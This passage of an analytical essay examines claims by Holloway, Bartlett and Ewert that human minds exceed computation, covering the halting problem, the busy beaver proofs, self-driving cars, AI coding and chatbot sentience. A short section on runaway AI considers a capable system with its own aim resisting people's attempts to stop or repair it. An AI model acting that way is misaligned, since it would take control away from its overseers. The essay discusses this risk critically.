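In 2018 Holloway argued the point with S. Joshua Swamidass, a computational biologist and critic of intelligent design, on Peaceful Science, the forum Swamidass founded. In the thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, Holloway began from Leonid Levin's theorem that, roughly, neither computation nor chance can be expected to increase the information one string of symbols carries about another. Holloway held that intelligence does create such information, and so must be a halting oracle.

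Swamidass asked for evidence that people create information in Levin's sense. Such evidence would be hard to get, because Levin's measure depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a string, and no program can compute that length for every string. Holloway replied, "I'm just arguing by definition here." He had defined intelligence as whatever creates this kind of information, which leaves open whether people have intelligence in that sense.

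Holloway argued empirically that programmers write a great deal of code that reliably halts, yet cannot write a program that produces such code. Swamidass answered that programmers often fail, and that they design their programs to guard against endless loops. The second point is stronger, because a programmer can choose to write a program that is easy to reason about, such as a loop that runs exactly ten times. The halting problem requires judging whether *any* given program halts, including one written to be confusing.

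Computers can also determine more about halting than Holloway allowed. In 2006 Byron Cook and colleagues at Microsoft described Terminator, a tool that automatically proves that systems software, such as device drivers, always finishes. The proof language Coq accepts a function only if it can confirm that the function finishes. Both tools sometimes fail on code that does halt, as do programmers. A contributor to *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a 2006 discussion on a mailing list for logicians, claimed only that people who debug programs have some information about halting, far less than an oracle would have, because they know that certain families of programs never stop.

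Swamidass also set Holloway a problem about a program that loops forever if a certain very large formula in Boolean logic is satisfiable, and otherwise halts. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. With 300 variables there are more possible assignments than atoms in the observable universe, and for a hard enough formula nobody could say whether the program halts.

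This shows that people are not full halting oracles. But a Turing machine, which has unlimited time, could settle the question by trying every combination. The example therefore concerns the limited time and memory of people and real computers, and a defender of partial oracles can accept it.

Swamidass's most ambitious claim was that halting oracles are logically impossible, in people or anything else. He used the standard proof, in which a program *g* does the opposite of what the decider predicts. Holloway objected that this rules out only deciders that are Turing machines. He said that ruling out every decider would require the premise that Turing machines cover all possible processes, and that if someone proved this premise, he would concede that intelligent design is false. Swamidass insisted that the proof did not depend on Turing machines.

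Holloway was right, because the proof requires *g* to be an ordinary program that contains the decider. If the decider is an oracle, no ordinary program can contain it, so *g* belongs to a larger class of machines, which the oracle isn't required to decide. Swamidass (2018) came close to granting this on 26 September, when he allowed a "divine loophole" in which no program can call God as a subroutine if God is more than a computational machine, so the contradiction never arises. The same loophole applies to a human mind that is more than a computational machine, but it doesn't settle whether any human mind fits that description, which was the question they started with.

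### From an infinite table to a non-physical realm

Holloway returned to the subject in a 2021 dialogue with an imaginary sceptic, *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem* (Mind Matters). The sceptic points out that a program could wait for a person's verdict on whether it halts and then do the opposite, so there is at least one program that the person cannot judge correctly. Holloway asks the sceptic to imagine a halting oracle, an infinite table that lists every ordinary program and whether it halts. A machine that uses such a table fails on the same kind of puzzle, so the puzzle doesn't prove that people lack access to one.

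So far, the dialogue makes the same correct point that Holloway had made to Swamidass. It then argues that an infinite table cannot exist physically, so if people really do decide halting better than all algorithms, they must be in touch with "an infinite, non-physical realm".

The dialogue treats the premise that people can outdo every possible algorithm as questionable, and this is the main difficulty. Holloway's evidence is that programmers are good at reasoning about their own code, which suggests at most that people can outdo every algorithm written so far. Even if a person could outdo all possible algorithms, it would not follow that the mind depends on another realm. Physicists have not proved that every physical process is computable, so the person might be using some uncomputable feature of the brain, which would be a major discovery in physics.

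### What would count as evidence

If someone correctly judged a million programs, a computer could give the same verdicts from a lookup table, a stored list of the programs and their answers. A computer could reproduce any finite record this way, and human records are always finite, so no score, however good, can prove that a person did something uncomputable.

Holloway can fairly reply that inference to the best explanation doesn't require proof. Nobody thinks people carry such a table in their heads, and a table would be a poor explanation if someone kept being right about new and harder programs. But the serious alternative to an oracle is a set of ordinary methods for spotting patterns and proving things, which also work on new cases.

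Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, in *My Publications*, raises a further difficulty by asking how anyone could verify a claimed halting oracle. He was criticising a proposal to look for one in physics, but the question applies to people too. We can confirm that a program halts by running it, but confirming that it runs forever requires a proof, and a machine that lists the proof system's theorems would eventually reach that proof. So as long as the rules of proof stay fixed, a single program could find every verdict we can confirm.

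People might add a new axiom and prove the verdict from it, but then somebody has to know that the axiom is true, which is the difficulty Lucas and Penrose ran into. The remaining possibility is that people may find the answers faster. According to *More Powerful Models*, a set of slides from a University of Washington computing course, an oracle for a decidable problem can at most make a Turing machine faster. A speed advantage is worth explaining, but it would not put the mind outside computation.

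### The busy beaver project

The busy beaver problem is a good real case for testing the hypothesis. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run on a blank tape before it stops. The largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops, among those with *n* states and two symbols, is now usually written BB(*n*), and the machine that achieves it is called a "busy beaver". For one to four states, the values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

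Anyone who knows BB(*n*) can determine whether an *n*-state machine that starts on a blank tape will halt by running it for BB(*n*) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt. No program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, since that would solve the halting problem. To find a single value, people have to prove that every machine that outlasts the champion, the longest-running machine known to halt, runs forever. Bartlett and Holloway think people have a special ability to produce such proofs.

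In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could show that no other five-state machine ran longer before stopping. By 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who writes as Skelet, had a program that settled all but 43 of the difficult machines. In 2022 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge to settle the question. Many of its volunteers had no academic post. In July 2024 they announced that BB(5) is 47,176,870. A contributor known only as mxdys had written the whole proof in Coq, which checked it.

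There are about 17 trillion possible rule tables for five-state machines. The collaborators cut this to about 181 million by filling in a rule only when a machine needed it, which avoids counting effectively the same machine many times. About 48 million of these halt and 133 million never do. A perfect oracle would therefore have cut Holloway's list of candidates to roughly a quarter of its length. To sort the machines, the collaborators wrote *deciders*, programs that try to prove that a given machine halts or that it doesn't, and stop without an answer if they can't.

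The simplest decider runs a machine and watches for repetition, where either the same state and tape recur or the same pattern recurs shifted along the tape. It settled about 127 million of the machines that never halt. Holloway recalls in the 2021 dialogue that, as a student, he thought he could solve the halting problem with a program that caught other programs repeating themselves. That method cannot work in general, but it settles most of the non-halting machines of this size.

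Another decider settled about six million more machines. It lists the short blocks of symbols that can appear on a machine's tape and treats any tape made of those blocks as possible. It then works out what the machine would do on such tapes and adds any new blocks that appear, repeating this until there are no more to add. The machine's real tape is always among these possible tapes, so if the machine never reaches a halting rule on any of them, it cannot halt.

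This is the same kind of reasoning as "the number is always odd". The decider finds something that is true at the start, stays true at every step, and rules out halting. People wrote the decider and proved that the method is sound, so Bartlett could say that they supplied the axiom. But the program found which fact to use for each of six million machines on its own, although the 2019 essay says that a computer cannot find the traits of programs that run forever unless someone programs them in.

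More elaborate deciders dealt with several thousand others, leaving 13 machines that needed individual proofs. Skelet #1 eventually repeats itself, but only after more than 10^51 steps, and each repetition takes over eight billion steps. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki worked this out with programs that speed up the simulation by treating long repetitive stretches of tape as single units. Skelet #17 needed a long argument by hand. These 13 machines are the best cases for human insight, but even here people ran simulations, guessed at patterns and proved their guesses. They wanted Coq to check the result because they knew they made mistakes.

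The six-state case is much harder. In 2025 mxdys showed that BB(6) is greater than 2↑↑↑5, which is a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on) whose height is the value of another tower of 65,536 twos. More than a thousand six-state machines were still undecided that year.

One of these, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will almost certainly never happen. The volunteers therefore believed that Antihydra runs forever, but in 2025 nobody could prove it. Their belief came from a probability estimate that a computer can make just as well.

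None of this refutes the oracle hypothesis. A lookup table can hold the answers for any finite list of machines, so success with five states could not show that the mind does anything uncomputable, and a partial oracle would also be expected to fail with six. But the evidence does bear on which explanation is best. The collaborators recorded in detail how they settled each case. A computer can carry out the methods they used, and it did carry out many of them. They got stuck on the machines that those methods could not settle. An oracle adds nothing to this explanation, and anyone who proposes one would still have to explain why it can settle Skelet #17 but not Antihydra.

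### Ewert's algorithmic view

Winston Ewert, a colleague of Bartlett and Holloway, thinks that human reasoning is computational. Ewert is a computer scientist who studied under Robert J. Marks at Baylor University and supports intelligent design. He set out his view in a chapter of *Minding the Brain* (Discovery Institute Press, 2023) and explained it in an interview that the institute's podcast, Intelligent Design the Future, re-broadcast as *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026).

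Ewert separates conscious experience, such as what it is like to feel cold, from problem-solving, by which he means anything that comes down to answering a question. He doubts that computation could explain experience and sets it aside. He argues that problem-solving can be modelled as "a computer running a really sophisticated algorithm".

Ewert also reaches his conclusion through the halting problem. He argues that almost any intellectual question can be turned into a question about whether some program halts. To find out whether a conclusion follows from some premises, one can write a program that tries every possible proof and halts when it finds one that works, so it halts only if the conclusion follows. (This doesn't cover everything. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, so a program couldn't disprove it by finding a single number as a counterexample.)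 People can answer a large and varied share of these questions but not all of them, which is what one would expect of a very good algorithm.

Much like Ewert, Holloway says people can solve a large part of the halting problem but not all of it, and concludes that they are partial oracles. Since both start from the same facts, those facts aren't evidence for the oracle model over Ewert's, nor are they strictly evidence for Ewert's, since some algorithm will fit any finite record of behaviour. Ewert's view does have a practical advantage, because researchers can write down a particular algorithm and compare its mistakes and timing with a person's.

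Ewert says in the interview that he probably disagrees with many of the volume's other contributors. *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (Mind Matters, 2025) also contrasts his position with Penrose's. Ewert still expects AI to fall short of people, but for a different reason. He thinks an algorithm can only create algorithms less sophisticated than itself.

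## What Bartlett concludes about general AI, runaway AI and chatbots

Bartlett's argument about axioms implies that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, will never exist. No single event could confirm that prediction. But between 2018 and 2024 Bartlett also made claims about particular technologies, and enough time has passed to compare some of them with what happened.

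### Self-driving cars

SAE, a professional society of automotive engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself without needing a person ready to take over, but only within set limits, such as certain streets or speeds, which a Level 5 car doesn't have. In *Self-driving vehicles are just around the corner* (2018), Bartlett called the gap between the two "an immense chasm". A Level 5 car must handle every driving situation, recognise which one it is in, notice when the situation changes and manage the change. With *n* situations there are *n*² − *n* possible transitions, so three situations give 6 and four give 12. Bartlett also knew from experience how easily people overlook cases. When he wrote a shipping calculator for an employer, a clerk assured him that he had all the rules, but the day before launch he found out that other areas had different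 ones.

Bartlett is right to warn about overlooked cases, but he overstates how quickly the difficulty grows. He writes that each new situation makes the project "an order of magnitude more difficult", yet going from 10 situations to 11 only raises the number of transitions from 90 to 110. He also assumes that each transition needs separate code, which isn't true of a system that learns to drive from examples.

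In 2018 Bartlett allowed that engineers might cross the chasm. By October 2020, in *Self-Driving Cars* (2020), he was calling the idea that machines could act like humans a "fundamental category mistake". He predicted that companies aiming straight for Level 5 would lose to those with "an ever-expanding Level 4", such as Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. His example of a company aiming straight for Level 5 was Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, had been promising full self-driving since 2016. A few months later, in a conversation that Mind Matters published as *#8 AI 2020 Smash Hit* (2021), Bartlett described Level 4 as "an engineering project" and Level 5 as "a philosophy project", and said that full Level 5 would probably never arrive.

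In another podcast with Marks and Holloway, *The 2020 AI Dirty Dozen Hyped Stories* (2021), Bartlett explained that driving is partly social. Drivers wave each other through, and in heavy traffic they sometimes form an extra, unmarked lane. He doubted that anyone could code a computer to understand all this.

The prediction about Level 4 has held up well. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 rides a week by June 2025 (The Michigan Engineer, *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience*, 2025). It had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026 (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). A Waymo vice president told Axios that running driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since a shortcut would eliminate its lead. But Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years working on self-driving,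 says much the same in an interview quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. He had a perfect demonstration drive with Waymo in about 2014, and he still describes the work as "not even near done".

In November 2020 Bartlett wrote for Mind Matters News that the future of Level 4 self-driving looked "very bright", citing General Motors' permit to test cars without safety drivers in San Francisco. California later removed the company's Cruise cars from its roads over safety, as Bartlett acknowledged in an essay Mind Matters News published around the start of 2024.

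The philosophical half of the claim, that driving is beyond any algorithm, has held up less well. The Level 4 successes that Bartlett described in 2020 were on slow, carefully mapped roads where pedestrians were unlikely to step out. Waymo now drives through San Francisco and Los Angeles among cyclists, pedestrians and impatient drivers, so Level 4 includes much of the social driving that Bartlett thought computers could not learn. If Level 4 keeps expanding, it is hard to say where the obstacles would stop being practical and become fundamental. SAE requires a Level 5 car to handle only the conditions that a typical human driver could manage. The remaining gap seems to be a long list of rare situations. Covering them all may never be worth the money, but that would not show that no algorithm could do it.

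### The people behind AI products

By October 2018 Bartlett had written two essays on the human work that goes into AI. In one, he argued that many products that look like pure AI "hide a lot of human effort behind a technological mask", in the words of the summary on Mind Matters News. In the other, he pointed out that millions of users supply training data without pay. Both observations still hold. Waymo has remote staff who advise its cars when they get stuck, and chatbot companies pay people to write and rate sample answers.

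Bartlett took the idea too far with ChatGPT. Around the start of 2023 he compared articles by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, with articles by Mind Matters News' own writers. He avoided ChatGPT because, he told readers, there was "a lot of evidence" of a human in the loop behind its responses. But ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its launch, and no staff could have checked its replies as they went out. The human involvement came earlier, when people trained the model.

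The difference matters for Bartlett's larger argument because a machine lacks the ability to answer hard questions if someone answers them for it while the product is running. A machine that learns from people's examples in training and then answers new questions alone does have that ability, much as a student does after lessons.

### Whether AI will replace developers

Bartlett's essay *Will AI Replace Developers?* (2024) opens with a marketing employee he calls Frank, who used a "no code" tool to build an application without telling the software team. The tool worked as designed, but Frank did not realise that anyone with a little technical knowledge could get every user's personal information from the server, and Singapore's government complained. Bartlett concludes that a developer's most important job is to negotiate the specification, the description of what the software should do,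 by asking what a feature will cost to maintain, whether it conflicts with other features and how people might abuse it. He writes that an AI that could write software from a complete and precise specification would not threaten his job, because nobody has ever given him such a specification.

The programmer Jarred Sumner came close to giving an AI a complete specification. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines. A job like this suits Bartlett's account because the old program already shows in detail what the new one must do. It also shows how much skilled work consists of carrying out a specification once someone has it.

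Infobae reported the same shift at Anthropic, where engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). *Software development is becoming a hybrid human AI collaboration* (2026) likewise finds that judgment and a grasp of a program's overall structure matter more as AI removes the need to remember details. Bartlett was right that people would still choose the goals and check the results. But AI has also helped people repeat Frank's mistake on a larger scale, by producing a lot of code with security and privacy flaws.

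This does not protect developers' jobs overall. A company still needs someone in charge, but it may want fewer engineers if one can supervise work that once needed a team. Some software developers have already lost jobs to AI.

Bartlett's examples also do not show that a computer cannot negotiate a specification. An AI can read an entire program, look for features that conflict or could be abused, and ask the client questions. People make the final decision about what software should do mainly because the software is for them, and that would remain true however capable the AI became.

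Checking is easier in programming than in most work. Willison (2026), in *12th March 2026*, recommends a *New York Times Magazine* article by Clive Thompson, who interviewed more than 70 developers. According to a passage that Willison quotes, letting AI agents release code is less reckless than it sounds because developers can tether them. The obvious way to do this is to run the code and see whether it works, whereas an editor has no equally quick test for an article.

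### Responsibility and the law

In *The Need for Accountability in AI-Generated Content* (2023), Bartlett argues that a named individual, usually the editor, and not a committee, should take responsibility for mistakes in AI-written text as if they were his or her own. The news site CNET had published 77 articles written with AI and had to correct 41 of them. One gave the yearly interest on $10,000 at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300.

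*Framework for AI Legislation* (2024) turns this into proposals for law. Publishers would mark AI-generated content visibly and in the code of web pages, so that readers could treat it with suitable scepticism and search engines could filter it out. The marks would distinguish text that nobody vouches for from text that a person or company does. Software companies would have to state which results they take responsibility for, and legislators would decide how copyright applies to training data. The proposals don't depend on any view of the mind. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, reaches a similar conclusion about labels for different reasons, arguing that they would help people judge what they read and respect individual expression.

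Bartlett doesn't call for limits on AI development itself, and says that current calls for legislation seem "largely motivated by fear of the unknown". He is suspicious of Musk's call for a pause in AI development and of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's request for regulation. He compares them to Sam Bankman-Fried, who campaigned for rules on cryptocurrency while stealing billions from customers. Leading companies sometimes want rules that keep rivals out, but a bad motive doesn't make a warning false. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had no commercial lead to protect, also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

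Naming a responsible person also doesn't ensure that they are in control. Bun's supervisor oversaw the replacement of nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone can read carefully. Such a supervisor has to rely on automatic tests and the AI's own reviews, and can be fully answerable for a fault they had little chance to find.

### Whether a limited AI could still run away

Bartlett has published very little on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or on people losing control of AI. The closest seems to be a remark in the podcast on hyped stories. A journalist had opened a news article by asking how the film *The Terminator* might have gone if Skynet, its military AI, had decided that it shouldn't be trusted with nuclear weapons. Bartlett mocked this opening as going to "total science fiction land", but gave no argument about the risk itself.

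Holloway and Marks supplied the arguments on that podcast. Marks said that the "singularity", in which AI builds ever better AI, will not happen because it would require creativity, which computers lack. Holloway said that Altman's grand claims would be correct if computers could reproduce human intelligence and feed it back into itself. Holloway thinks they can't, and so rejects the claims. But something less than a copy of the human mind might also be enough to start runaway AI.

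An AI could do great harm if it pursued an aim that people did not want and could get round their attempts to stop it. A capable, poorly controlled system could do this without fully copying human thought, let alone solving uncomputable problems. Frank's application exposed everyone's data without any intelligence. In the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, a faulty security update crashed millions of computers. People could repair both because neither program acted to stop them. A capable system with an aim of its own might resist repair, and ordinary planning could be enough for it to do so.

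Bartlett's advice as an engineer also favours caution. In the 2018 driving essay he says that the number of situations that cause errors is at least double what even experts can list. On the podcast he compared AI to engineers' equations for oil pumps, which hold within a certain range and have no relation to reality outside it. He added that a new AI trading tool would change the market it was meant to predict. These points are reasons to fear some unknowns, and many people who worry about advanced AI make them too.

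Holloway cites Rice's theorem, which in its usual form says that no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. He argues from this that an AI cannot always determine when it can be trusted. The theorem also rules out a universal checker for AI safety. Engineers can still prove properties of programs designed to allow such proofs, and they can test other programs, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to try.

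If AI could not find new starting assumptions, people might still outwit it in unfamiliar situations. How much this would help depends on where the gap between minds and machines lies, and a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is already hard to outwit in many fields. Rejecting Bartlett's argument doesn't make runaway AI likely, because that depends on what aims AI systems acquire and how well people can detect and correct those aims.

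### Ewert's limit on self-improvement

Ewert's claim that an algorithm can create only algorithms less sophisticated than itself is a more definite objection to the singularity. If the claim is right, people could build only AI inferior to themselves, and that AI could build only something worse. The argument depends on what "sophisticated" means.

Since Ewert treats almost any intellectual question as a question about halting, one natural measure of an algorithm's ability is how many halting questions it answers correctly. Suppose that program *A* writes program *B*. A programmer can make a third program that runs *A* and then runs whatever *A* has written, and it will answer every question that *B* answers. So if a program's ability is defined to include everything that the programs it writes can do, none of them can surpass it, though one can equal it, because a program can print an exact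 copy of itself. But this definition doesn't stop *B* from being far more capable than anything that existed before.

If we credit the builder only with the questions it answers itself, Ewert's claim is false. A program that works only from Peano arithmetic can write a second program that also has the consistency axiom, and the second will answer halting questions that the first cannot.

Another possible measure is K(*q*), the length of the shortest program that produces *q*. If a program *p* takes no input and prints *q*, then

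K(*q*) ≤ length of *p* + *c*,

where *c* is a small overhead. A program working alone therefore cannot print anything much more complex than itself. If it also reads some data *d*, the limit rises:

K(*q*) ≤ length of *p* + length of *d* + *c*.

A fairly short program can process trillions of words and produce a model with hundreds of billions of learned numbers, so outside data does escape this limit. Length is also a poor measure of ability, because a long random string is highly complex by this standard but can do nothing.

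On the podcast, Holloway compared self-improving AI to a perpetual-motion machine that makes information instead of energy. But an AI that reads new data and runs experiments takes in information from outside, just as a solar panel takes in energy. Ability can also grow without new data. The rules of the board game Go already determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes enormous computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, started in 2017 with only the rules, played against itself and became stronger than any human player. Marks credits the programmers for the creativity of its predecessor, AlphaGo, but that program played far better than they did.

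AI now also helps to build better AI. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where Bartlett would expect computers to do best.

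People still direct this research, so it is not runaway AI. Ewert could attribute the improvement to those people and the outside data. But real AI systems nearly always have outside data, so a limit that applies only to systems without it would not prevent one generation of AI from helping to build a better one.

### Chatbots, truth and sentience

Bartlett's main essay on chatbots, *Why ChatGPT Won't Replace Google* (2023), is about reliability. He argues that neither ChatGPT nor Google's search engine cares about truth, because both are algorithms and "you can't code the human mind into algorithms". He says Google at least sends users to pages by people who do care, whereas with ChatGPT "you never leave the algorithm". That contrast has since faded, because chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, and Google puts AI-written summaries above its links. A tool can also be accurate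 without caring about truth, as thermometers usually are, so users have to judge a chatbot by its record.

Bartlett was right to warn readers in early 2023 that GPT-3 and ChatGPT invented sources. On the 2020 podcast he had noted that GPT-3 named a president of the United States for the year 1600, said that a blade of grass has one or two eyes, and failed at arithmetic with large numbers. These errors were good reasons not to rely on GPT-3, but they were weak evidence about the limits of computers in general, since later language models do advanced mathematics.

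Bartlett's conclusions do not concern sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, and his 2019 argument explicitly leaves out consciousness. Marks, not Bartlett, says on the podcast that AI will never be sentient. Sentience made headlines in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, partly because it described having feelings and a fear of being switched off. Google disagreed and later dismissed him. Bartlett mentioned LaMDA only in passing that year, calling it "recently controversial" in a Mind Matters News article about a test of language models.

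An unsigned Mind Matters article from June 2022 went much further and treated the failure to build minds as evidence for a soul. This evidence is weak because engineers in 2022 had been working on AI for less than a lifetime and understood little about how brains produce experience. They would probably have failed whether or not people have souls. The argument also depends on having a test for success. If no behaviour could ever show that a machine has a mind, failure was guaranteed, so it isn't evidence of anything.

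Fluent text cannot serve as that test. A language model learns from vast amounts of writing by people who describe their feelings, so it would produce convincing descriptions of fear whether or not it felt any. It can be just as convincing in the role of a squirrel, or of a machine with no feelings. Clumsy text doesn't show a lack of feeling either, because babies and dogs have feelings but can't answer questions about blades of grass.

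Researchers have therefore looked for evidence inside the systems. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues use scientific theories of consciousness to derive features to look for in a system's design. For example, one theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so researchers can check whether an AI has a similar arrangement. Finding such features raises the probability of consciousness but doesn't prove it, because the theories conflict and all of them might be wrong. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that many users will believe an AI companion is conscious when it isn't, and that a very unfamiliar form of consciousness could arise in AI without anyone recognising it.
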